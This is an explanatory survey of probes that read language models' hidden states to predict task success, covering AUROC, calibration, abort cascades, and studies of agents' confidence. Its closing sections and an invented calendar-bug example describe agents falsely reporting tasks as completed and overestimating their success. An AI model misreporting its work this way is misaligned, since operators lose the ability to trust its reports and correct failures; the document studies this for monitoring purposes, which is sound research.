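# When success probes and self-reports disagree with what AI agents achieve

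## Probes, self-reports and outcomes: what it means for them to disagree

A success probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model will succeed at its task. Researchers have built such probes for models that answer questions, models that write code, and agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a terminal or a web browser, reads the result and chooses its next action. A reliable early prediction would let an operator stop a failing attempt or hand it to a person. But probes often predict success for attempts that later fail, and agents often report success when they have failed. Whether such a disagreement reveals anything about the model depends on how the prediction, the self-report and the final verdict are each produced.

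### Runs, outcomes and self-reports

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the model's written thoughts, its actions and the observations that came back. The outcome is whether the agent succeeded at the task, as determined by something outside the model. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For coding tasks, the outcome usually depends on a suite of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from popular Python projects, counts a solution as a success only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none that passed before. Benchmarks commonly hide those tests from the agent so that it cannot tailor its code to them.

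A self-report is a model's statement about its own success. In an agent's run, it is often a plain claim that the work is done. Researchers can also ask the model for a number, such as an 80% chance of being correct, which they call verbal confidence.

Researchers can measure log-probability confidence without asking the model how confident it is. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. Researchers combine these probabilities into one score, usually by averaging their logarithms so that long answers are not penalized. The score measures how likely the model was to write those words, which can differ from the chance that the words are right.

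### How researchers train a success probe

A language model processes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, called a hidden state. The rest of the model's computation uses these hidden states, so they can carry information that never appears in the text.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) covers a simple case, in which the model writes one program per problem and uses no tools. Di Cicco gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. That state consists of 2,560 numbers per layer. The model then wrote its programs, and Di Cicco labeled each one 1 if it passed the unit tests and 0 if it failed. The model passed 178 problems at the first attempt and failed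 266.

Pairs of this kind, a hidden state h with its label, are the training data. The probe turns h into a probability of success:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the successes and low for the failures, while the language model stays fixed. Di Cicco trained on 80% of the problems, tested on the other 20%, and repeated the procedure over 50 random splits.

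The weights w describe a direction in the space of hidden states, and there are quicker ways to find such a direction. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the average hidden state for questions a model answered correctly and the average for questions it got wrong. A new question scores higher the further its hidden state lies towards the "correct" end of this direction.

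A probe can read an agent's hidden state at many points in a run. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate probe for each round in a text-based crafting game and a simulated web shop. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action in that round, labelled with the eventual result of the whole run. A sensible opening move is therefore labelled "failure" if the agent blunders ten rounds later, so a probe trained this way learns to forecast how the run will end rather than to judge the current step.

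Researchers mostly keep their probes linear because a powerful classifier can memorise its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a second task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They then subtracted the accuracy on that task from the accuracy on the real one. Linear probes showed a larger difference than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy on the real task.

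### What AUROC and calibration measure

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a probe gives two successful runs 0.9 and 0.6, and three failed runs 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. It orders five of the six success-failure pairs correctly, missing only 0.6 against 0.7, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Di Cicco's probe reached 0.881 on problems not used to train it. When the runs come from many tasks, most pairs compare runs of different tasks, so a high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the probe can tell successful runs from failed runs of the same task.

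A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match how often runs succeed, so that about 80% of the runs to which it gives 80% succeed. A calibrated predictor may still be unable to distinguish successes from failures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, a probe that gives every success 0.99 and every failure 0.98 has an AUROC of 1.0, but its probabilities are useless because it gives failed runs a 98% chance of success.

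Both measures apply to self-reports as well as to probes, but a comparison between two signals can depend on how each is computed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they computed its token probabilities. With the bare question, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for verbal confidence. With the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability, they reached 0.757, so the choice of preceding text changed which signal appeared better.

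### What the routine controls rule out

One of two checks that researchers run on nearly every probe is to test it on tasks that played no part in training. Ruan and colleagues, for example, had eight runs of each crafting task and put all eight in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe could have identified a task and repeated the result it had learned in training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same rule to hidden states from a single chain of reasoning, which are very similar to one another.

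Testing a probe on held-out tasks rules out memorisation of those tasks, but the probe may still rely on properties that old and new tasks share. Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657, on new problems as well as old ones. After removing the linear effect of prompt length from every dimension of the hidden state, Di Cicco still measured 0.842, so length explains only a little of that probe's performance. This correction doesn't test whether the probe relies on other shared properties, such as a problem's topic or difficulty.

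The other check is to shuffle the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the labels of the training examples, leaves the hidden states and the test labels alone, and trains the probe again. The new probe should perform at chance. If it does better, something in the procedure is inflating the scores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for the correctness of medical answers scored between 0.710 and 0.770 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. The best single layer still reached 0.622 on shuffled labels, which shows how high a score can get by luck when a researcher tries many layers and reports the best one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer and token position beforehand and running the final test once.

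The medical paper concludes from the collapse under shuffled labels that its probe reads correctness and no spurious structure. The control doesn't support that conclusion, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the hidden state, including spurious features. A probe that read only prompt length would also fall to chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which uses the same control on models of brain recordings, acknowledges that label permutation does not test for every form of leakage or confounding.

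A probe can pass its controls and still detect something other than whether the agent succeeded. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of two open models that repair software. The controls gave the expected results. Shuffled labels and random noise scored near chance, and an input that encoded the outcome scored 1.000. But the same hidden states also revealed which software project the agent was working on, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and accounted for up to 98% of the variation in trajectory length. If an agent does well on one project and badly on another, a probe can improve its predictions by recognising the project, even on tasks it has never seen.

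Even a probe that clears these hurdles shows only a correlation. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a classifier may find information that the model never uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the hidden state. A failed probe is also weak evidence. According to the summary of this literature in *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property where the researcher looked.

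### Why a good probe still predicts success for runs that fail

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs succeed. A probe predicts success for 80% of those, or 160 runs. It also predicts success for 20% of the 800 failures, which is another 160. Of the 320 runs the probe predicted would succeed, half failed.

Nothing has gone wrong with this probe. If the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.88, the same as Di Cicco's. The failures simply outnumber the successes four to one, so a small fraction of them fills half of the predicted group. The share changes with the base rate, meaning the proportion of all runs that succeed:

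| Successes in 1,000 runs | Predicted successes | Of these, failures | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 230 | 190 | 83% |
| 200 | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 800 | 680 | 40 | 6% |

The probe ranks equally well in every row. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* reports the same pattern for six classifiers. Their AUROC stayed almost flat as the proportion of positives changed, while the reliability of their positive predictions changed with it. Agents often have low success rates. Of the 80,036 runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed from older Llama-3 models on coding tasks, 83% failed. In a second collection, from a stronger model, 52% failed. Even if a probe had the same AUROC on both collections, the share of its predicted successes that failed would be less than half as large in the second.

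Part of the disagreement also comes from turning a probability into a yes or no. If the probe in the example is calibrated, its forecasts for the 320 runs above its threshold average 50%, which matches their actual success rate. The forecasts contradict the outcomes when someone reads "above the threshold" as "will succeed".

### Where a disagreement can come from

Much of the disagreement comes from ordinary uncertainty. Language models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so an agent that solves a task seven times in ten may fail it on any given run. The best possible forecast from the prompt alone is then 70%, and the agent will still fail about three runs in ten. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this randomness in their experiments by making the models always choose the most probable token. Agents face further uncertainty from their surroundings, since a tool's output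 in round nine isn't available to a probe applied in round two.

Sometimes the outcome label is wrong and the probe is right. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that an agent could write a correct script and still fail because the tests looked for it at a path that the instructions never mentioned. Such errors make the link between hidden states and outcomes harder to measure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated the effect by corrupting known fractions of the labels and retraining, and concluded that the mislabelling in their data was too rare to hide a moderate signal.

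A probe can also fail when it is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions. Across six models, the probes predicted success at placing cities in countries with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.88, but only between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Testing on held-out tasks doesn't reveal this problem if they come from the same source as the training tasks. Ruan and colleagues say this is true of their own splits, and advise collecting fresh labelled data and training a new probe whenever conditions change.

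The remaining possibility is that the probe detects something that correlated with success in the training data, rather than success itself. The trivia probe's results hint at this. Some of the models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, and those questions clustered at the low extreme of the probe's scale, further out than questions the models got wrong, although both kinds were labelled "incorrect". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may therefore represent confidence. If so, a confident mistake would consistently score high.

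Only this last source of disagreement, where the probe tracks a stand-in for success, is evidence about what the probe encodes. The resulting errors are concentrated in runs where the stand-in and success differ, rather than scattered as chance errors would be. Researchers can look for this pattern by dividing the runs according to a fact that already holds when the probe is applied, such as whether the agent has misdiagnosed the problem. If the probe gives both groups an 80% chance of success, but one group succeeds far less often, its estimate doesn't account for the misdiagnosis. A weak result on unfamiliar material is harder to interpret, because a signal may fail to carry over whether it represents success or a stand-in.

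### An invented run and four readings of it

In an invented example, users of a calendar program complain that some appointments appear a day early, and a coding agent receives the bug report. The bug is in the file that converts times before storing them. The agent misreads the report, concludes that the bug is in the code that displays dates, and edits that code. It then writes a test for the function it changed. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. The benchmark's hidden tests, which store an appointment and read it back, fail.

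Suppose that a success probe, reading the hidden state just after the agent's own test has passed, gives the run 0.9. The self-report and the probe agree with each other, and both disagree with the outcome. Four readings of the probe are candidates, and three of them would explain the high score:

- Difficulty: the probe reads how hard the task is, and the model usually solves small date bugs like this one.
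- Commitment: the probe reads the model's readiness to settle on an answer, which is high because the agent has stopped looking for other causes.
- Coherence: the probe reads how well the latest step fits the history before it, and the edit, the test and the passing result all fit the mistaken diagnosis.
- Progress: the probe reads real movement towards the goal, in which case it should have given this run a low score, since no step touched the faulty file.

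## How well activations predict success before it happens

A language model's hidden states, or activations, often predict whether it will succeed, sometimes before it writes anything. Researchers usually read these activations once for a single question, just before or just after the model answers, and repeatedly during an agent's run.

### Before the model writes anything

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their trivia probes to the six open models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of a question, before the model began its answer. They compared the probes with the model's stated confidence and with a text classifier. The classifier was trained on the same trivia results but saw only the wording of each question, which a separate OpenAI model had converted into numbers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

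| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

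On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the wording of a trivia question is enough to predict the result fairly well. The hidden-state probe did better on other subjects, beating both alternatives in 22 of 24 comparisons in the four middle rows. It failed to beat Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on simple sums and the text classifier for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals. Training the probe on 2,560 trivia questions gave the same performance as training it on the full set of 48,540.

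Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that the text of the question lacks. A stricter test would compare a model's own hidden states with those of another model reading the same question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained correctness classifiers on both. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) summarises their work as showing that cases where models disagree can reveal information about a model's competence that only its own hidden states contain, but only in some domains.

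The hidden states did hold some information about GSM8K, even though the trivia probes failed on it. Probes trained on GSM8K questions gave decent predictions for other GSM8K questions.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* confirms that a probe trained on mathematics can predict success at mathematics in advance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, a linear probe averaged 0.84 across three sets of problems. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words in the problem reached 0.64, and problem length alone reached 0.61. The probe's advantage was smaller for programming. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe scored 0.91 and word frequencies scored 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, word frequencies did slightly better than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

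The same paper examines whether hidden states represent how hard a problem is for people or for the model itself. It uses about 4,000 problems from an American school mathematics contest, with difficulty scores based on students' performance. Linear probes recovered the human difficulty ranking well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They recovered the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. But for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The hidden states therefore contain an estimate of what is hard for this model as well as for people. Using such probes to send each problem to a suitable model from a pool matched the accuracy of the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at 70% lower cost.

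A linear probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success less well when the model reasoned for longer. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 92.0% at the highest, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states still reached 0.76 at the highest setting. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* infers that the information remains but is no longer in a form that a linear probe can use.

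Its other results only partly support this explanation. The neural network predicted success rates on the contest problems less well than the linear probe at every reasoning setting, and its correlation was only 0.11 at the highest. Longer reasoning may leave more of the outcome undecided at the point where the probe is applied, in which case no probe could predict that part. Failures also fell from about 13% of problems to 8%, which makes the AUROC less certain.

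### From the first round of an agent's run

Ruan and colleagues ran three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in the crafting game TextCraft and the simulated shop WebShop. Each model did 800 runs in each environment, attempting 100 tasks eight times each in TextCraft and 200 tasks four times each in WebShop.

In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. Success in WebShop was harder to predict at first. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third, and later went above 0.92. For Llama-3.2-3B, it stayed near chance for two rounds before the probe became useful.

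Ruan and colleagues compared the probes with a classifier that used only the agent's observable behaviour: the probabilities of its action tokens, the amount of text so far and the number of error messages. This classifier was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth. Adding its features to the hidden states did not improve predictions. Unlike those features, the hidden state can represent what the task asks for, so the probes' early advantage may come partly from recognising which tasks are hard.

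The paper has several runs of every task but never reports whether the probe ranks a successful run above a failed run of the same task. Without that comparison, a high pooled AUROC can come from separating easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose an agent has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and succeeds in seven out of eight runs of each easy task and one out of eight runs of each hard task. A predictor that only separates easy tasks from hard ones would give all eight runs of a task the same score, but its pooled AUROC would be 0.875, about the same as the best first-round result in TextCraft. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do compare runs of the same task, for agents that repair software.

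The rise on WebShop is harder to attribute to the original request, which doesn't change between rounds. The later probes may use what happened during the run. That could still be information about difficulty, since the first search results show whether the shop stocks a match. Each probe is also tested only on runs still in progress, so the mix of runs changes as some finish.

### Stopping runs without losing too many successes

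Ruan and colleagues use their probes to save computation. After each of the first six rounds, a gate ends the run if the probe's failure score is above a threshold. They call this series of gates an abort cascade. Its main risk is stopping a run that would have succeeded. They measure this risk by recall, the share of eventually successful runs that pass every gate.

Controlling each gate separately does not control recall for the whole run. If two gates each pass 98% of the successful runs, then 98% survive both gates when they stop the same runs, but only 96% survive when they stop different ones. The procedure therefore sets the gates jointly:

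- A fifth of the tasks serve to set the thresholds. For a required pass rate at one gate, such as 95%, the procedure chooses the lowest threshold at which the successful runs give 95% confidence that the true pass rate is at least that high.
- Another fifth serve to choose the pass rates. With six possible rates at each of six gates, there are 46,656 combinations. The procedure keeps the one that saves the most tokens while recall stays at least two percentage points above the operator's target. If no combination qualifies, it stops no runs.
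- The remaining three-fifths test the result.

The next table gives the percentage of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the tasks. The single gate is the best policy that can stop runs at only one round.

| Environment and model | Cascade, 90% recall target | Single gate, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
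| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3 | 29.9 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 2.8 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 | 8.3 | 41.5 |

The cascade helps most when the probe becomes accurate only in later rounds, because the cascade can wait until then. Access to the hidden states also increased the savings. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, at the 95% target, a cascade based on the probe saved 41.6% of tokens, compared with 9.9% for one based on observable behaviour.

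Average recall stayed within 0.024 of the target in all the configurations tested, but the two-point margin doesn't guarantee recall on each split. In a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, recall fell below the target in as many as four of 20 splits. To get a formal guarantee, the operator has to freeze the gates, apply them to fresh runs and calculate a lower confidence bound on recall from the runs that succeed. At 95% confidence, the bound from n successful runs can't exceed 0.05^(1/n), even if all of them survive the gates. This means 114 successes can support a recall target of at most about 97.4%, and a target of 99% needs about 299.

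The guarantee holds whatever information the probe uses. A cascade that only recognised hard tasks would still save tokens by giving up on them, though the operator would lose the few runs that would have solved them. The savings therefore show that the prediction is useful, but not that the probe has detected a mistake in the run it stops.

Ruan and colleagues also tested the method on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where they expected it to struggle. Over 477 runs of 120 tasks, Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 250 times and the probe scored 0.815. With a 95% recall target, the cascade saved 10.7% of tokens and achieved 94.3% recall. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded only 106 times, and its probe scored 0.764. There were too few successes to set strict thresholds with confidence, so the cascade let most runs continue and saved only about 2% to 4% of tokens.

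### Failure three steps ahead

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much higher score in the same environment, an AUROC of 0.989, for linear probes trained to predict a failure three steps in advance. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which alternated written reasoning with actions. The probes scored far above a baseline that used the agent's behaviour and controls that used random projections or shuffled labels.

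Failed runs in such environments may last longer, so a probe could predict failure by estimating how many steps have passed. To check for this, the researchers removed the step number from the hidden states with a linear correction, and the AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 in every layer. The probes also averaged 0.99 on task types absent from their training data, and a replication with Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 0.97 to 0.98.

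The score fell from 0.989 to between 0.88 and 0.91 on two new collections of runs generated with different random seeds. It was 0.88 to 0.90 on a separate ALFWorld split, with about 970 runs in total. These figures are a better guide to how the probe would do on new runs, and they suggest that part of the original score depended on the particular collection.

The study interprets its signal as the agent losing track of its objective. The directions for different kinds of failure were very similar, with cosines of at least 0.79, which the study takes as evidence of a single "about-to-fail" axis. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A probe for task difficulty would also produce a shared axis, since hard tasks can cause failures of every kind. Probes identified the task from the same hidden states with 83.4% balanced accuracy. None of the study's controls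 compares successful and failed runs of the same task.

Other researchers train probes to predict something closer than the end of the run. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) labels individual steps as successes or failures and trains a probe at each step. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) predicts properties of the program an agent is working on, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for full correctness.

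### Whether a probe carries over to other tasks

In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to detect errors on one task generalised only to tasks that required similar skills. This suggests that hidden states don't contain a single, general signal of correctness.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation by training probes on seven sets of questions. The probes read the model's hidden state at the end of each answer it had written. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines transferred better (correlation 0.59).

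That correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer, so the angle between two probes only roughly predicts transfer. "Orthogonal" is also a loose description of cosines up to 0.5. Each hidden state in the paper's main model has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate partial overlap.

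Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found smaller cosines. They gave five models correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and took the average difference in hidden states between the two as a direction. The cosines between the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were mostly below 0.17, and none was much above 0.31.

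The transfer test compared the accuracy of choosing the answer furthest along the science direction with that of choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using the science direction raised the accuracy of three small models by 5 to 13 percentage points, while using a direction learned from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45 points. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose a plausible ending to a passage, using the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

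One result from Armstrong and colleagues shows why a small cosine is weak evidence for separate signals. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16 in absolute value, yet the science direction improved accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while the biology direction did not improve it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small, noisy set of biology examples. If they are right, the model may use much the same direction for both subjects, since two estimates of a single direction can have a small cosine when one is mostly noise.

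Other studies find more overlap. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) removed the directions that probes used for one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still worked on the types they were trained on but transferred to only some of the others. The researchers conclude that some directions are shared, typically by three to six domains. Transfer also depends on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), one probe trained on arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instructions, but reached 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to assess truth. Probes still failed to generalise to harder tasks.

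Training a probe on several tasks can improve its predictions on a new task, but it may still do worse than a probe trained on that task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a probe trained on TruthfulQA that scored below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47, on HaluEval, a set of questions with hallucinated answers. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. In three of the models tested, training on several datasets together improved transfer to two sets of science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 percentage points over training on one dataset. Azizian and colleagues trained on six of their seven tasks and still saw a substantial drop on the seventh compared with a probe trained on that task.

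### A probe that transfers may be following the model's opinion

Even successful transfer doesn't prove that a probe detects correctness. A model's judgment of its answers usually matches their correctness, so a probe trained on correctness can learn to detect that judgment instead. Lu separated the two by finding answers that the model misjudged.

Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. For each of these, Lu took one correct and one wrong answer, asked the model whether each was right, and kept only the pairs where the model was confident in both judgements. The probe read the hidden state at the end of each answer, before Lu asked the model whether the answer was right.

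Lu then computed a direction from the correctness labels alone. Each question supplied one correct and one wrong answer, so differences in difficulty between questions couldn't have produced this direction. When applied to the other subject, the direction scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, whereas a probe for correctness should do the opposite. This happened for all four models, whichever subject the direction was computed from, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874.

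Lu estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness. The self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement on the other subject with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441. Differences in answer length and token probability didn't explain the pattern.

The model is confident and often wrong about itself in this selected group of answers, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary probe would be misled. It also doesn't identify what produces the model's judgement. Lu notes that the signal may reflect endorsement or commitment as well as an attempt to check the answer.

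Lu's result concerns completed answers and may not extend to a probe that reads an agent mid-run. But it shows that a probe can predict outcomes well, and transfer to a new subject, while tracking something other than correctness. The agent studies show that hidden states contain usable information about how a run will end, but not whether that information concerns the task, the model's assessment of its own work or the actual state of the run.

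## Agents that report success they did not achieve

AI agents often report success on tasks they have failed, and models usually overestimate their chance of success. Before starting a task, an agent can base a forecast only on the task and its setting. During the work, it can update its estimate using the results so far, and at the end it makes a completion claim. A false completion claim is already wrong when the agent makes it, unlike a reasonable forecast that turns out wrong because of what happens later.

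### Forecasts before a run and reviews after it

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of the probability of success at several points for the same 100 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, then estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. It could read files and search the code's history but could not run anything.

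For a forecast, the second agent saw only the task and the existing code. For a review, it also saw the first agent's finished patch. In another version of the review, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast | Review | Review looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
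| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, yet in its reviews it estimated an average 77% chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern agentic overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

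The size of the gap depends partly on the benchmark. SWE-bench Pro is hard, and the same estimates would look less inflated on tasks that the agents solved more often. But the estimates were also poor at ranking solved tasks above failed ones, and the benchmark's difficulty doesn't explain that.

For all three models, the forecast had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the forecast was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

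Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates for every model, but it didn't always make them more informative. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 11 percentage points on solved tasks and 12 points on failed ones. A uniform drop of this kind improves calibration when most tasks fail, but it doesn't help anyone find the failures. A simple statistical rescaling of the ordinary reviews worked much better. It reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-seeking reviews. (This error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, computed over groups of predictions with similar confidence.)

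For the other two models, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the bug search found some real problems, although neither difference is statistically significant. In one failed task, the agent's one-line patch added a field to a list. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success, but the bug-seeking reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another function would still leave the field out of the output.

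The reviewer was a separate agent from the one that wrote the patch, so these figures measure how a model judges work by an agent like itself, not what the first agent would have reported. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. The estimates were too high in every combination, so a model's preference for its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

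### Estimates during the run

The same study collected estimates when the first agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Average confidence fell as the run went on, from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, so a drop was not a reliable warning of failure. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by an average of 46 points, compared with 38 in failed runs. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes that figure is very uncertain.

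Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instead had the agent doing the task state its confidence at every step. The tasks included WebShop, ALFWorld and simulated copies of real websites. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step was higher than its success rate on all five sets of tasks, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. This comparison may overstate the model's overconfidence, because the prompt asked how likely the chosen action was to help complete the task, and an action can be helpful in a run that later fails.

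A running estimate can also seem informative because of how researchers combine the steps. On ALFWorld, a score based on the product of the step confidences predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Matsnev then replaced every confidence with a random number and still got 0.92 to 0.94. Using 1 divided by the number of steps as the score gave 0.96 to 0.99. The combined score therefore mostly measured how short the run was, and short runs on ALFWorld tend to succeed.

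### Completion claims that contradict the record

A false success is an agent's claim that it completed a task when the outcome check shows it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common these claims are among failed runs on two benchmarks.

On tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a program checks whether the system ends in the state the task required. Of the 9,876 runs by eight models that Advani analysed, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. The search classed 36% of the failures as false successes, 44% as honest failures, and the rest as ambiguous. Human labels matched these classifications in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

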